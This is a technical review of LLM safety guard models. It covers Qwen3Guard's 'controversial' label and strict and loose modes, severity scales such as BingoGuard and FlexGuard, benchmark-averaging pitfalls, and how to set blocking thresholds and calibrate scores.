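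As a simplified example, suppose one model trains on twice as many safe examples as a balanced model would, and another on twice as many unsafe ones. This halves the odds of "unsafe" in the first model and doubles them in the second. A text that a balanced model would score at 0.60 then gets 0.43 from the first and 0.75 from the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the two labels differ, so the method labels the text controversial. A text with a balanced score of 0.70 gets 0.54 and 0.82, so both models label it unsafe. In this example, the controversial texts are those with a balanced score between one third and two thirds.

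The "controversial" label is defined by disagreement between policies, but the method assigns it to texts near a model's decision boundary. Some texts score near 0.5 because datasets with different policies label similar texts differently, and these texts fit the definition. But a text can also score near 0.5 because it uses unfamiliar slang or because annotators mislabeled similar texts. The method would call such a text controversial even if every policy forbade it.

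The Qwen team credits the idea of a controversial label to earlier work, almost certainly ShieldLM. Human annotators assigned ShieldLM's labels, although the Qwen team says the earlier work's labels came from rule-based heuristics. Human annotation makes the labels more expensive, but also better evidence that people would disagree about the text.

### Strict mode and loose mode

Qwen3Guard blocks controversial content in strict mode and passes it in loose mode, so one model can serve operators whether they want to block such content or allow it. Aegis needed two guards for this. Stream Qwen3Guard has the same modes.

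*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing platform, criticizes this design as too rigid. It argues that with two fixed modes, an operator can't set a different policy for each harm category or adjust the guard's sensitivity continuously. It also argues that an operator can't tune a threshold, because the guard writes its verdict as text.

The objection about categories is weak. Qwen3Guard also names a harm category, so an operator's software could block controversial content about self-harm and pass controversial content about politics. The objection about thresholds holds for an operator who receives only the written verdict. But Qwen has released the models, and anyone who runs one can read the probabilities of its answer tokens. The modes are most useful to operators who can't or don't want to use those probabilities.

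### Test sets with different policies

Public test sets differ in what they count as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows this by plotting the precision and recall of several guards on two sets of prompts and two sets of responses. A guard that is stricter than a test set's policy catches most of the unsafe items but also flags many labelled safe, so it has high recall and low precision. WildGuard fits the Aegis test set well but is too strict for OpenAI's moderation data.

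The F1 scores in the report contradict the idea that one test set is simply harder than the other, because every guard should then do worse on the harder set.

| Guard | Aegis prompts | OpenAI's moderation data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |

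WildGuard does much better than ShieldGemma on Aegis but much worse on OpenAI's data. The same reversal appears within a single model, Qwen3Guard. Switching its controversial texts from one binary label to the other lowers its score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by more than 12 on OpenAI's data, so neither label for those texts could suit both test sets.

The Qwen team found more inconsistency among prompt test sets than among response test sets. They attribute this to designers disagreeing about when to intervene. Some let a doubtful prompt through and rely on the main model to answer it safely, while others stop it before it reaches the main model. A response leaves less room for this disagreement because the main model has already answered.

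### The effect of adding the label

The best evidence for the "controversial" label comes from comparing two versions of the 4-billion-parameter guard, one trained with the label and one without. The table shows their F1 on the seven English prompt sets, with averages calculated from the rows above.

| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
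| OpenAI's moderation data | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

With the better mode for each test set, the three-label guard scores about 10 points higher than the two-label guard on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's data, and nearly 5 points higher on Aegis. On the other four sets, the difference is less than a point. The average rises from 85.8 to 89.4. But if the operator has to use one mode for everything, the three-label guard does slightly worse than the two-label guard. So the gain seems to come from being able to choose how strictly to separate safe from unsafe, rather than from getting better at recognizing unsafe prompts.

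On responses, the gains are small and mixed. The two-label guard averages 82.2, strict mode 83.1 and loose mode 81.1. Most of strict mode's advantage comes from one test set, Qwen's own collection of model reasoning and responses, where F1 rises from 77.1 to 82.5. On the other six sets, strict mode scores higher on three and lower on three. Choosing the better mode for each set raises the overall average only to 83.4. This fits the team's finding that response test sets follow more similar policies, which leaves little to gain from choosing between them.

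The comparison lacks a binary guard with a threshold tuned for each test set. The two-label guard might have gained as much on ToxicChat if the team had required a higher score before flagging a prompt. This is plausible because two guards in the Aegis results had very different F1 scores despite having almost the same area under the curve.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, came close to testing this. They tuned thresholds for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as a baseline for their own guard, but calculated its score from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" alone. If Qwen3Guard gives a text 0.90 for "controversial", 0.06 for "unsafe" and 0.04 for "safe", their formula leaves out the 0.90 and gives a score of 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. When a text is probably controversial, the score therefore depends on the small probabilities of the other two labels. A fair test would tune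 the threshold of a guard trained on two labels and compare it with the strict and loose modes of a three-label guard on the same data.

### The headline average

The Qwen report gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an average F1 of 90.0 on the English prompt sets, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier guard, the multilingual model PolyGuard. But according to a note under the table, the 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each test set, which was loose mode for ToxicChat and OpenAI's data and strict mode for the other five.

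Averaging the scores in the same table gives 86.2 for strict mode alone and 86.3 for loose mode alone, both below PolyGuard's average. Qwen3Guard leads only if its mode can change between test sets while PolyGuard's setting stays fixed.

Other guards would also gain from such a choice. NemoGuard, an NVIDIA guard in the same table, averages 82.9. Taking the better of PolyGuard and NemoGuard on each test set gives an average of 88.6, which cuts Qwen's lead from 3 points to 1.4. The comparison is imperfect because it uses two separate models where Qwen uses one, but it shows how much an average can rise when the evaluator picks the better score for each test set after seeing the results.

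The best defence of the 90.0, which uses the better mode for each test set, is that an operator knows its own policy. A company that runs a children's tutor can choose strict mode and keep it, so it doesn't need one setting that suits both OpenAI's data and Aegis. On this view, the 90.0 is a fair estimate of what operators would get, and the fixed-mode averages are lowered by a problem that no single operator has.

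That is a good reason to report the 90.0, but not to compare it with PolyGuard's 87.0, because an operator who knows its policy could also adjust a rival guard, at least one that provides a score. The operator also has to pick the right mode before seeing the results. This should be easy when the modes differ by more than 12 points, as they do on ToxicChat, because testing both on a modest sample of labelled prompts would show which is better. On the test sets where the modes are closer, a wrong choice lowers the score by only 2 or 3 points.

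Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in an outside test of the same Qwen3Guard on five prompt sets. It averaged 79.7 in strict mode and 84.0 in loose mode, while BingoGuard, a guard that predicts severity levels, averaged 84.4. Qwen3Guard's average rises to 85.7 if the better mode is chosen for each set, so it leads only when the mode can change between sets.

The Qwen guard leads on responses in both strict and loose mode. In the Qwen report, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, while the best earlier guard, WildGuard, averages 79.9. Ding and colleagues found almost no difference between the modes on responses, with averages of 87.4 and 87.6.

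### How much text falls in the middle

The effect of each mode depends on how much text the guard labels controversial, which varies greatly between languages. RTP-LX is a test of toxic prompts that native speakers adapted into many languages. The table shows F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in five of these languages.

| Language | Strict mode | Loose mode |
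|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |

Scores for the five languages are within 4 points of each other in strict mode but spread over 34 points in loose mode. Loose mode can only remove flags, so its lower scores must come from toxic prompts that the guard labelled controversial. The guard seems to detect toxic prompts about equally well in all five languages, but it is much less likely to label them unsafe in Arabic and Japanese. Some of the gap may come from differences between the adapted prompts. Still, an operator who tests loose mode in English and then launches in Arabic could get a far more permissive guard than expected.

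Strict mode isn't always better for other languages, though. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing guard, compares the modes on another multilingual test, where the same Qwen3Guard averages 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. Loose mode is ahead in every language listed, including Arabic. The right mode depends on the policy behind the test as well as the language.

The choice also matters when researchers use a guard to measure other models' safety. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) gave three Arabic language models 49,620 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, then used Qwen3Guard to judge the responses.

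| Model | Unsafe responses, loose mode | Unsafe responses, strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Fanar 2 | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Karnak 1 | 9.1% | 19.8% |

Strict mode more than doubles each model's failure rate but doesn't change the ranking. The guard labelled more of each model's responses controversial than unsafe, so most failures in strict mode are responses on which policies supposedly differ.

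Abdelnasser and colleagues used strict mode for their main analyses. On 1,440 responses, it matched human labels 84.7% of the time, close to the 85.8% on which the two human annotators agreed before a third person settled their disputes. They deliberately included many flagged responses in this sample, so the guard's accuracy on ordinary traffic could be quite different. Strict mode is also a more natural choice here than in an ordinary chatbot, because every prompt in the benchmark was harmful by design. A response that might be innocent in another conversation is more likely to be dangerous when the user has just asked for help with a crime.

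## How are levels of severity defined and learned?

A severity scale ranks content by how much harm it could do, whereas Qwen's "controversial" label marks content on which policies differ, regardless of how harmful it is. In the household cleaners example, a scale might put a refusal at level 0, a warning about which products not to mix at level 1, and the amounts and conditions that produce the most gas at level 3.

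Annotators need a rubric for each topic to apply such a scale consistently, because the features that make an answer worse differ between topics. Detail makes an answer about weapons more dangerous, while for hateful content it matters more whether the text calls for action against a group. Annotators must also be able to tell neighbouring levels apart, or the extra levels only add noise to the training data. Training the guard also requires examples at every level, which are hard to collect because most public datasets label responses only as safe or unsafe, and well-trained chatbots rarely write the most harmful responses.

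Even a good rubric ranks content only within its own topic, so level 3 for profanity may not be as harmful as level 3 for weapons.

### The scales of Azure and PKU-SafeRLHF

Azure's moderation service grades text from 0 to 7 in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the level reflects how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. An operator can also choose a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels such as 4 and 5. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* also uses a four-step scale: safe, low, medium and high.

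Each level has a description and an example. In the self-harm category, telling a colleague not to "keep killing yourself" over a project is level 0, and a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes is level 2. Instructions for suicide are level 6, and praise of suicide is level 7.

This scale suits published posts better than prompts. A grieving person who mentions thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is at level 3, above the Oedipus example. That rating makes some sense for a post, which could affect other readers, but only the chatbot reads a prompt, and this person needs an answer. The levels are also not ordered purely by harm. In the hate category, text that praises or protects an identity group is at level 2, above neutral mentions at levels 0 and 1.

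*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset with 19 harm categories and three severity levels, from minor to severe. A guard trained on it was much better at telling safe text from unsafe, with an F1 of 0.93, than at grading severity, where its F1 was 0.49 for level 1, 0.81 for level 2 and 0.67 for level 3. It did worst on minor harm: it found just under half of the level 1 cases, and nearly half of its level 1 labels were wrong.

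### BingoGuard's rubrics

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model built mostly at Salesforce. It labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and grades responses from 0 (benign) to 4 (extreme risk of harm). Its policy covers 11 topics, divided into 60 subtopics. The topics are weapons, violent crime, sex crimes, non-violent illegal activities, self-harm, hate and discrimination, sexual content, profanity, misinformation, invasion of privacy and intellectual property.

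With help from ethics specialists in companies and universities, the team chose seven dimensions that make a response more or less harmful.

| Dimension | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Educational | Malicious |
| Content | Discusses harmful behaviour | Gives instructions or incites it |
| Impact | Affects individuals | Affects groups or society |
| Context | Harmful only in some contexts | Harmful in any context |
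| Subjectivity | Reports facts | Gives opinions |
| Attitude | Warns against the harm | Supports it |
| Graphic detail | Absent | Present |

They then wrote a description of levels 1 to 4 for each topic. For privacy invasion, a level 1 response explains the threat in an educational way, and a level 2 response describes in general terms how someone might invade another's privacy. A level 3 response gives detailed instructions or real personal data. A level 4 response endorses the invasion and gives usable instructions, with possible effects on a whole group or on public order.

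A response that is severe on one of the seven dimensions and mild on another is hard to grade, because the dimensions have no fixed weights. For example, if the detailed answer about cleaners ended with a sincere warning not to try it, its content would be severe but its attitude mild. The paper has a similar problem with privacy. Its summary of the rubric requires a level 3 response to endorse the invasion of privacy, while the full version requires endorsement only at level 4. Detailed instructions with a warning attached would be level 3 under the full version but hard to place under the summary.

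Annotators also need rules for unclear cases, because otherwise two annotators could agree about the harm but disagree about its level. If a text has several plausible readings, Yin and colleagues tell annotators to choose the lowest level that fits. For example, a response about consuming "coke" might refer to cocaine or to Coca-Cola. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes a Singaporean test set with the same harm categories that Tan and colleagues used for LionGuard 2. Its labellers must choose the higher level if a text meets the criteria for both levels of a category. The two rules are compatible because the first applies to texts with an uncertain meaning, and the second to texts that clearly contain both mild and serious harm.

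### Responses written to a chosen level

Because having people grade a large training set was too expensive, Yin and colleagues had annotators check and select 1,733 example responses, between 273 and 502 for each of levels 1 to 4. The team set some aside for testing and used the rest to build separate text generators for each level. These generators then wrote more responses, and each response was labelled with the level its generator was built to produce, without anyone checking the labels individually.

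The method makes severity labels easy to produce, but an answer from the level 3 generator is labelled 3 even if it is vague. The generators for different levels may also differ in tone, length or frequently used phrases, and the guard could learn to recognize these differences instead of severity.

Of the 54,897 examples in the full training set, only 2,600 are responses with severity labels. The rest are 35,575 prompts and 16,722 responses with safe or unsafe labels. The guard treats severity as a separate task and writes the level as text. Training uses standard cross-entropy, which doesn't take the order of the levels into account as an ordinal loss would.

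The team also made the safe-or-unsafe data harder. They trained an early version of the guard, looked for level 2 to 4 responses that it wrongly labelled safe, and replaced easier examples with them. To avoid adding responses that were actually harmless, they required WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 to flag each replacement.

### How well people and models assign the levels

The test set, BingoGuardTest, has 988 responses with severity levels that people checked. To measure agreement, six annotators graded 200 of these responses, with at least three grading each one. Fleiss's kappa was 0.53 and the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. Ordinal alpha penalizes near misses less, so its higher value suggests that annotators often chose neighbouring levels when they disagreed.

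An alpha of 0.67 barely reaches the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement on ordinary chatbot responses would probably be lower, because the responses in this test were written to fit a particular level and annotators had already discarded those that didn't.

On the same test, the guard's *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for levels 1 to 4, was 78.4. GPT-4o scored 44.2 with only instructions and 54.3 when also given five examples. A 3-billion-parameter version of BingoGuard scored 73.6, so the task doesn't seem to need a large model.

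Some of this lead may come from familiarity. The test responses and the examples behind the generators come from the same pool, so the guard, unlike GPT-4o, trained on text that resembles the test in style as well as in severity. Comparing the guard with the annotators also suggests this. Cohen's kappa between the final label and one randomly chosen annotator's label was 0.57, which would mean agreement on about 68% of responses if the four levels were equally common. The guard's macro-F1 suggests that it matched the final labels more often than that. The guard may have averaged out individual annotators' mistakes, or it may have picked up traces of how the responses were written. A test on responses from ordinary chatbots would help to separate these explanations.

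### Detection at each level

Severity labels are useful for testing even if a guard never outputs them, because they show which kinds of harm a binary guard misses. The table gives the percentage of BingoGuardTest responses that each guard labelled unsafe. MD-Judge classifies only responses.

| Guard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |
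| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 72.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |

Llama Guard 3 misses about a quarter of level 4 responses, a serious weakness that the overall figures don't show. This matters far more than its low detection rate at level 1. Both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard detect level 4 responses slightly less often than level 3 responses. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard's results are due to its training data, which they judge to be mostly level 3 or 4. That would explain why it does poorly at levels 1 and 2, but not why it detects level 4 less often than level 3.

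BingoGuard's advantage is clearest at level 2, where its detection rate is 5 points higher than ShieldGemma's and nearly 7 points higher than GPT-4o's. The team's search for missed responses should also have helped most at this level.

#### Why the team left out level 1

All the guards, including BingoGuard, label most level 1 responses as safe. Yin and colleagues tried adding level 1 responses to the safe-or-unsafe training data as unsafe examples. This improved detection on their own test but lowered the guard's scores on other test sets, so they left level 1 out. They suggest other policies treat such responses as safe.

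A comparison with Azure's scale supports this explanation. For hateful content, BingoGuard's level 1 has almost the same wording as Azure's levels 0 and 1, which Azure's shorter scale merges into 0. BingoGuard's level 1 includes official statistics and factual news reports about identity groups. Its level 2 corresponds roughly to Azure's level 3, its level 3 to Azure's levels 4 and 5, and its level 4 to Azure's levels 6 and 7. Under Azure's definitions, the 19.3% of level 1 hate responses that were flagged would be false positives, so a lower percentage would be better.

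The warning about household cleaners fits level 1 because it is educational and disapproving. An operator who blocked it would remove useful safety advice.

The severity examples include level 1 but the binary examples don't, so BingoGuard can label the same response "safe" in one task and "level 1" in the other. An operator who wants to catch level 1 content has to rely on the severity output, where the guard's F1 for that level is 73.0.

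### Does learning severity improve detection?

Yin and colleagues claim in their abstract that including severity levels in training "significantly enhances detection performance". Their comparison doesn't support this if they mean the severity labels. They trained two sizes of the guard with and without the 2,600 severity examples, then measured each model's average F1 on three public sets of responses and its detection rate on BingoGuardTest.

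| Guard | Average F1, public tests | Detection, BingoGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, with severity | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, without | 84.5 | 78.9 |
| 3 billion parameters, with severity | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| 3 billion parameters, without | 83.1 | 76.7 |

Removing the severity examples slightly improved three of the four results. None of the differences is larger than 0.4 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The body of the paper concludes that the severity task has little or no effect on binary detection.

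The claim is easier to defend if it is about training on responses from several severity levels. When the team replaced easy responses with missed ones from levels 2 to 4, the larger guard's average F1 rose from 82.1 to 84.1 and its detection rate from 75.9 to 79.2. But the new responses differed from the old ones in both difficulty and severity. To separate the two effects, the team would have to compare equally difficult training sets, one with responses from several levels and one from a single level.

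Learning to separate safe from unsafe responses does seem to help the guard grade severity. A version of the 8-billion-parameter guard trained only on severity had a macro-F1 of 69.3, compared with 78.4 for the version trained on both. This is plausible because the binary tasks have about 20 times as many examples, and the guard can use what it learns from them when it grades a response.

### Does the score already measure severity?

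Yin and colleagues argue that a guard model's probability of "unsafe" is only weakly related to severity. If so, developers can't rely on it as a severity measure in place of rubrics. Cross-entropy training gives some reason to expect this weak relationship, because it pushes the probability towards 1 for both mildly and extremely harmful responses.

Part of the evidence is the average probability of "unsafe" at each severity level. For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, this average doesn't rise consistently with severity. BingoGuard's average follows severity better, but its average and Llama Guard 3's are both above 0.9 at all four levels.

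These averages are misleading. BingoGuard labels only 19.3% of level 1 responses unsafe, so the other 80.7% must have an unsafe probability below 0.5, and the average over all level 1 responses could not exceed 0.60. The averages must therefore cover only the responses each guard flagged. Leaving out the low scores removes most of the difference between the levels.

BingoGuard's detection rate, the share of responses it scores above 0.5, rises from 19.3% at level 1 to 75.2% at level 2 and 95.2% at level 3, then barely changes at level 4. Its score therefore separates mild from serious harm but can do little to distinguish serious from extreme harm.

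The team also took 279 prompts that had several responses of different severity and checked whether the probabilities ranked the responses correctly. The order was wrong for 56 prompts with Llama Guard 3 (20%), 70 with MD-Judge (25%) and 80 with BingoGuard (29%). Random scores would order two responses wrongly half the time, and three or more responses more often. The probabilities therefore contain a good deal of information about severity, but not enough to replace a severity label.

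BingoGuard did worst on this check, even though it was the only one of the three guards trained on severity levels. Learning to output the correct severity level evidently didn't make its "unsafe" probability a better measure of severity. An operator who wants a severity level from BingoGuard should use its separate severity task.

### Newer graded guards and tests

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRACE* that tests for guard models typically have only binary labels. Their own test also labels a model's reasoning and includes quotations that justify each label, but every verdict is still either safe or unsafe.

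FlexBench, the test that Ding and colleagues built alongside FlexGuard, has five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs in seven harm categories. Half of the items are benign, and the other four tiers are equally common, so every level has enough examples to test. The rubrics base severity on how clear the intent is, how complete the harmful action is and how widely the harm could spread. A prompt's grade depends on the harm that could follow, while a response's grade depends on the harm in the text itself. Azure's scale doesn't make this distinction.

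A language model first proposed a category and a tier for each item, with reasons. Trained annotators then corrected its labels in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled the remaining disagreements. This raised annotation speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. Like ExpGuard's bankers, the annotators may have accepted the model's labels too readily.

#### Training on graded scores

To train FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues needed severity scores for public datasets that had only binary labels. They gave a language model their rubric and had it score each text from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each tier. They compared three models on 1,000 texts that people had labelled from scratch. The best, Doubao-1.6-Pro, chose the same tier as the human labellers for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. GPT-5 did so for 51.8% and 52.8%, so the choice of model has a large effect on the labels even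 when the rubric is the same.

Doubao ranked the texts better than these percentages suggest. The rank correlation between its scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Many of its mistakes were probably off by only one tier.

The team then adjusted each score to fit the dataset's original label. Safe texts had to lie between 0 and 40, and unsafe texts between 40 and 100. If *r* is the model's score, the adjusted score is

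```
safe text:    0.4 · r
unsafe text:  40 + 0.6 · r
```

A text that the model scored at 70 gets 28 if its dataset label is safe and 82 if it is unsafe. The adjustment corrects scores that contradict the label, but it also changes scores that don't. For example, it raises an unsafe text's score from 50, in the moderate tier, to 70, in the high tier. Agreement with the human tiers still rose by about two percentage points, to 72.1% for prompts and 65.1% for responses.

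The most useful result is a comparison of guards trained on different labels. The table shows their average F1 on FlexBench across three policies, which differ in how many severity tiers count as unsafe.

| Training labels | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores, low for safe texts and high for unsafe ones | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Rubric scores, adjusted | 77.9 | 77.7 |
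| Rubric scores, adjusted, with further reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 80.3 |

Random scores, which turn the binary label into a number without adding information about severity, gave no real benefit, while rubric scores raised F1 by about 13 points. This result is better evidence for severity labels than BingoGuard's comparison, because the test requires the guard to separate several levels of harm, whereas a guard can do well on a binary test with a fixed policy without distinguishing levels of severity.

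The 13-point gain is probably an overestimate, though. The guard trained on binary labels is a weak baseline, more than 10 points behind Qwen3Guard on the same test. The training scores and the test labels also follow the same rubric. And FlexGuard learned to write out its reasons before giving a score, so its gains may come partly from the reasoning.

Severity levels learned under a different rubric helped much less. On FlexBench responses, BingoGuard averaged 76.6 and the PKU-SafeRLHF guard 76.9, almost the same as Qwen3Guard's 76.6. Ding and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each of these guards under each policy, but their score for Qwen3Guard ignores the probability of "controversial". A developer who adopts an existing severity guard should therefore check that its levels match the distinctions the operator cares about.

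#### Grading web text and agents' actions

Severity scales are also used outside chat moderation. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) graded web pages from 0 to 5 before using them to train a language model. A GPT-4 model scored 10,000 texts, and the team trained a small classifier on those scores. At one point the paper calls these texts "expert-annotated", although a language model annotated them.

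To miss as little harmful text as possible, Maini and colleagues used the higher of the scores given by the small classifier and by a larger language model following the same rubric as the final grade. Suppose each model rates 10% of texts too high and 10% too low, independently of the other. Taking the higher score leaves only 1% of texts rated too low but rates 19% too high. The team could tolerate ratings that were too high better than a chatbot operator could, because they had a language model rewrite many harmful pages with context and explanations rather than simply deleting them. They also turned the pages graded 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

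*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) applies a scale from L0 to L6 to the actions of AI agents that use email, calendars and cloud storage. A program assigns the level from recorded facts, such as whether an action is reversible and what privileges the agent used. Three language models then graded plain descriptions of the same episodes without seeing the program's level or the tags used to assign it. The test used all 94 episodes above L0 and 94 randomly chosen episodes at L0, so that easy, harmless cases would not dominate the results.

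Because the levels are ordered, the evaluation also measures how far the model's level is from the program's on average, and whether the model tends to grade too high or too low. BingoGuard's macro-F1 measures neither, since it counts a level 4 response labelled level 1 as no worse a mistake than one labelled level 3.

Agents' actions are easier to grade objectively than chatbot responses, because a program can check whether an agent permanently deleted a file but has no similar way to measure how much harm an insult does.

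## How does a score or a grade become a decision to block?

An operator turns a guard's score into a decision by picking a threshold and blocking every text that scores above it. Published tests mostly use 0.5, which is the best choice only if blocking a safe text does as much harm as passing an unsafe one. The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does and on whether the score is an accurate probability.

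### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a guard gives a response a score *s*, and *s* really is the probability that the response is unsafe. Let *F* be the cost of blocking a safe response and *M* the cost of missing an unsafe one. The expected costs of the two actions are

```
block:  (1 − s) · F
pass:   s · M
```

Blocking is cheaper when *s* · *M* is larger than (1 − *s*) · *F*, which rearranges to

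```
s > F / (F + M)
```

Suppose the score is the probability that a response is unsafe. If a false block has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For a response with a score of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 from blocking and 1.8 from passing, so the operator should block it even though it is probably safe.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worse for a guard to miss harmful content or to flag harmless content, and the answer may depend on the product. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure on the grounds that missing harmful content is riskier than a false alarm. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue from their work at Apple that a guard that flags 10% of harmless queries could drive users away, and that working systems often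 need a false positive rate below 1%.

Ranking guards by F1 involves an implicit assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false block. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses average F1 as its headline number. For a calibrated score, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the guard can reach. A guard with a best F1 of 0.80 therefore reaches it at a threshold of 0.40, which is the right threshold if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false block. An operator for whom a miss is nine times as bad might do better with a guard lower in the ranking.

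### When unsafe text is rare

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, and a guard has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 prompts, the guard would flag these:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are right. If a false block counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9, the guard does more harm than passing everything. Passing everything would miss all 100 harmful cases, for a total of 900, while the guard's 10 misses and 999 false blocks total 1,089. The guard is better than passing everything only if a miss is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false block.

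The cost formula should have prevented this, because at least 10% of texts with a calibrated score above 0.1 are unsafe. The scores are probably too high for this traffic. A guard trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts overestimates the risk where unsafe prompts are rare. The operator can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the odds that a prompt in the traffic is unsafe. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and the traffic has odds of 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 99 / 999, which is a probability of 0.09. To block at a corrected probability of 0.1, the operator must raise the threshold on the original score from 0.1 to 0.991. This correction assumes that the safe and unsafe prompts in the traffic each resemble those in the training data.

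Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, point out that operators often don't know what share of their traffic is unsafe. Estimating it takes a lot of labelling, since 10,000 random prompts would contain only about ten unsafe ones. The false positive rate is easier to estimate. Because nearly all traffic is safe, it is close to the share of all prompts that the guard flags (1.09% in the paper's example). An operator can raise the threshold until this share is tolerable, then have people check a sample of the flagged prompts.

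### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often texts are unsafe, so that about 80% of texts scored 0.8 are unsafe. Researchers usually measure how far a guard falls short with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They first convert each score into a confidence in the verdict, so a score of 0.1 becomes 90% confidence in "safe". They then sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right:

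```
ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |
```

Here *n_b* is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.98, and 90% of them are right. The other 400 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.70, and 65% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a guard useful. If 1 text in 1,000 is unsafe, a guard that gives every text a score of 0.001 has an ECE of zero but catches none of the unsafe texts.

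*Temperature scaling* is a simple way to correct overconfident scores. The developer divides the guard's logits by a number *T*, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples. If *T* is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, for example, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. The ranking of texts stays the same, and no score crosses 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold don't change. But an operator who considers missing a harmful text nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one would use a threshold of 0.1, and would now block the text whose score rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

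#### The 2024 study

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 public datasets. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE), in percent, for the six guards that could classify prompts. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, leaves out two test sets that contain only unsafe prompts.

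| Guard | All seven prompt sets | Five sets with safe and unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 |

On a set with only unsafe prompts, a guard that confidently flags everything has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), so including these two sets favours strict guards. Without them, the permissive Aegis guard has the lowest error and the other five have nearly equal errors. All six still have an ECE above 10%, which the team counts as poor calibration. On responses, MD-Judge had the lowest ECE, at 11.4%, and the other eight guards ranged from 17.8% to 28.0%.

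Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Some of the measured error probably comes from differences in policy, though, because a guard that applies its own policy with high confidence will look overconfident on a test set that follows another. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 5.0% on XSTest but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data, which has a more lenient policy.

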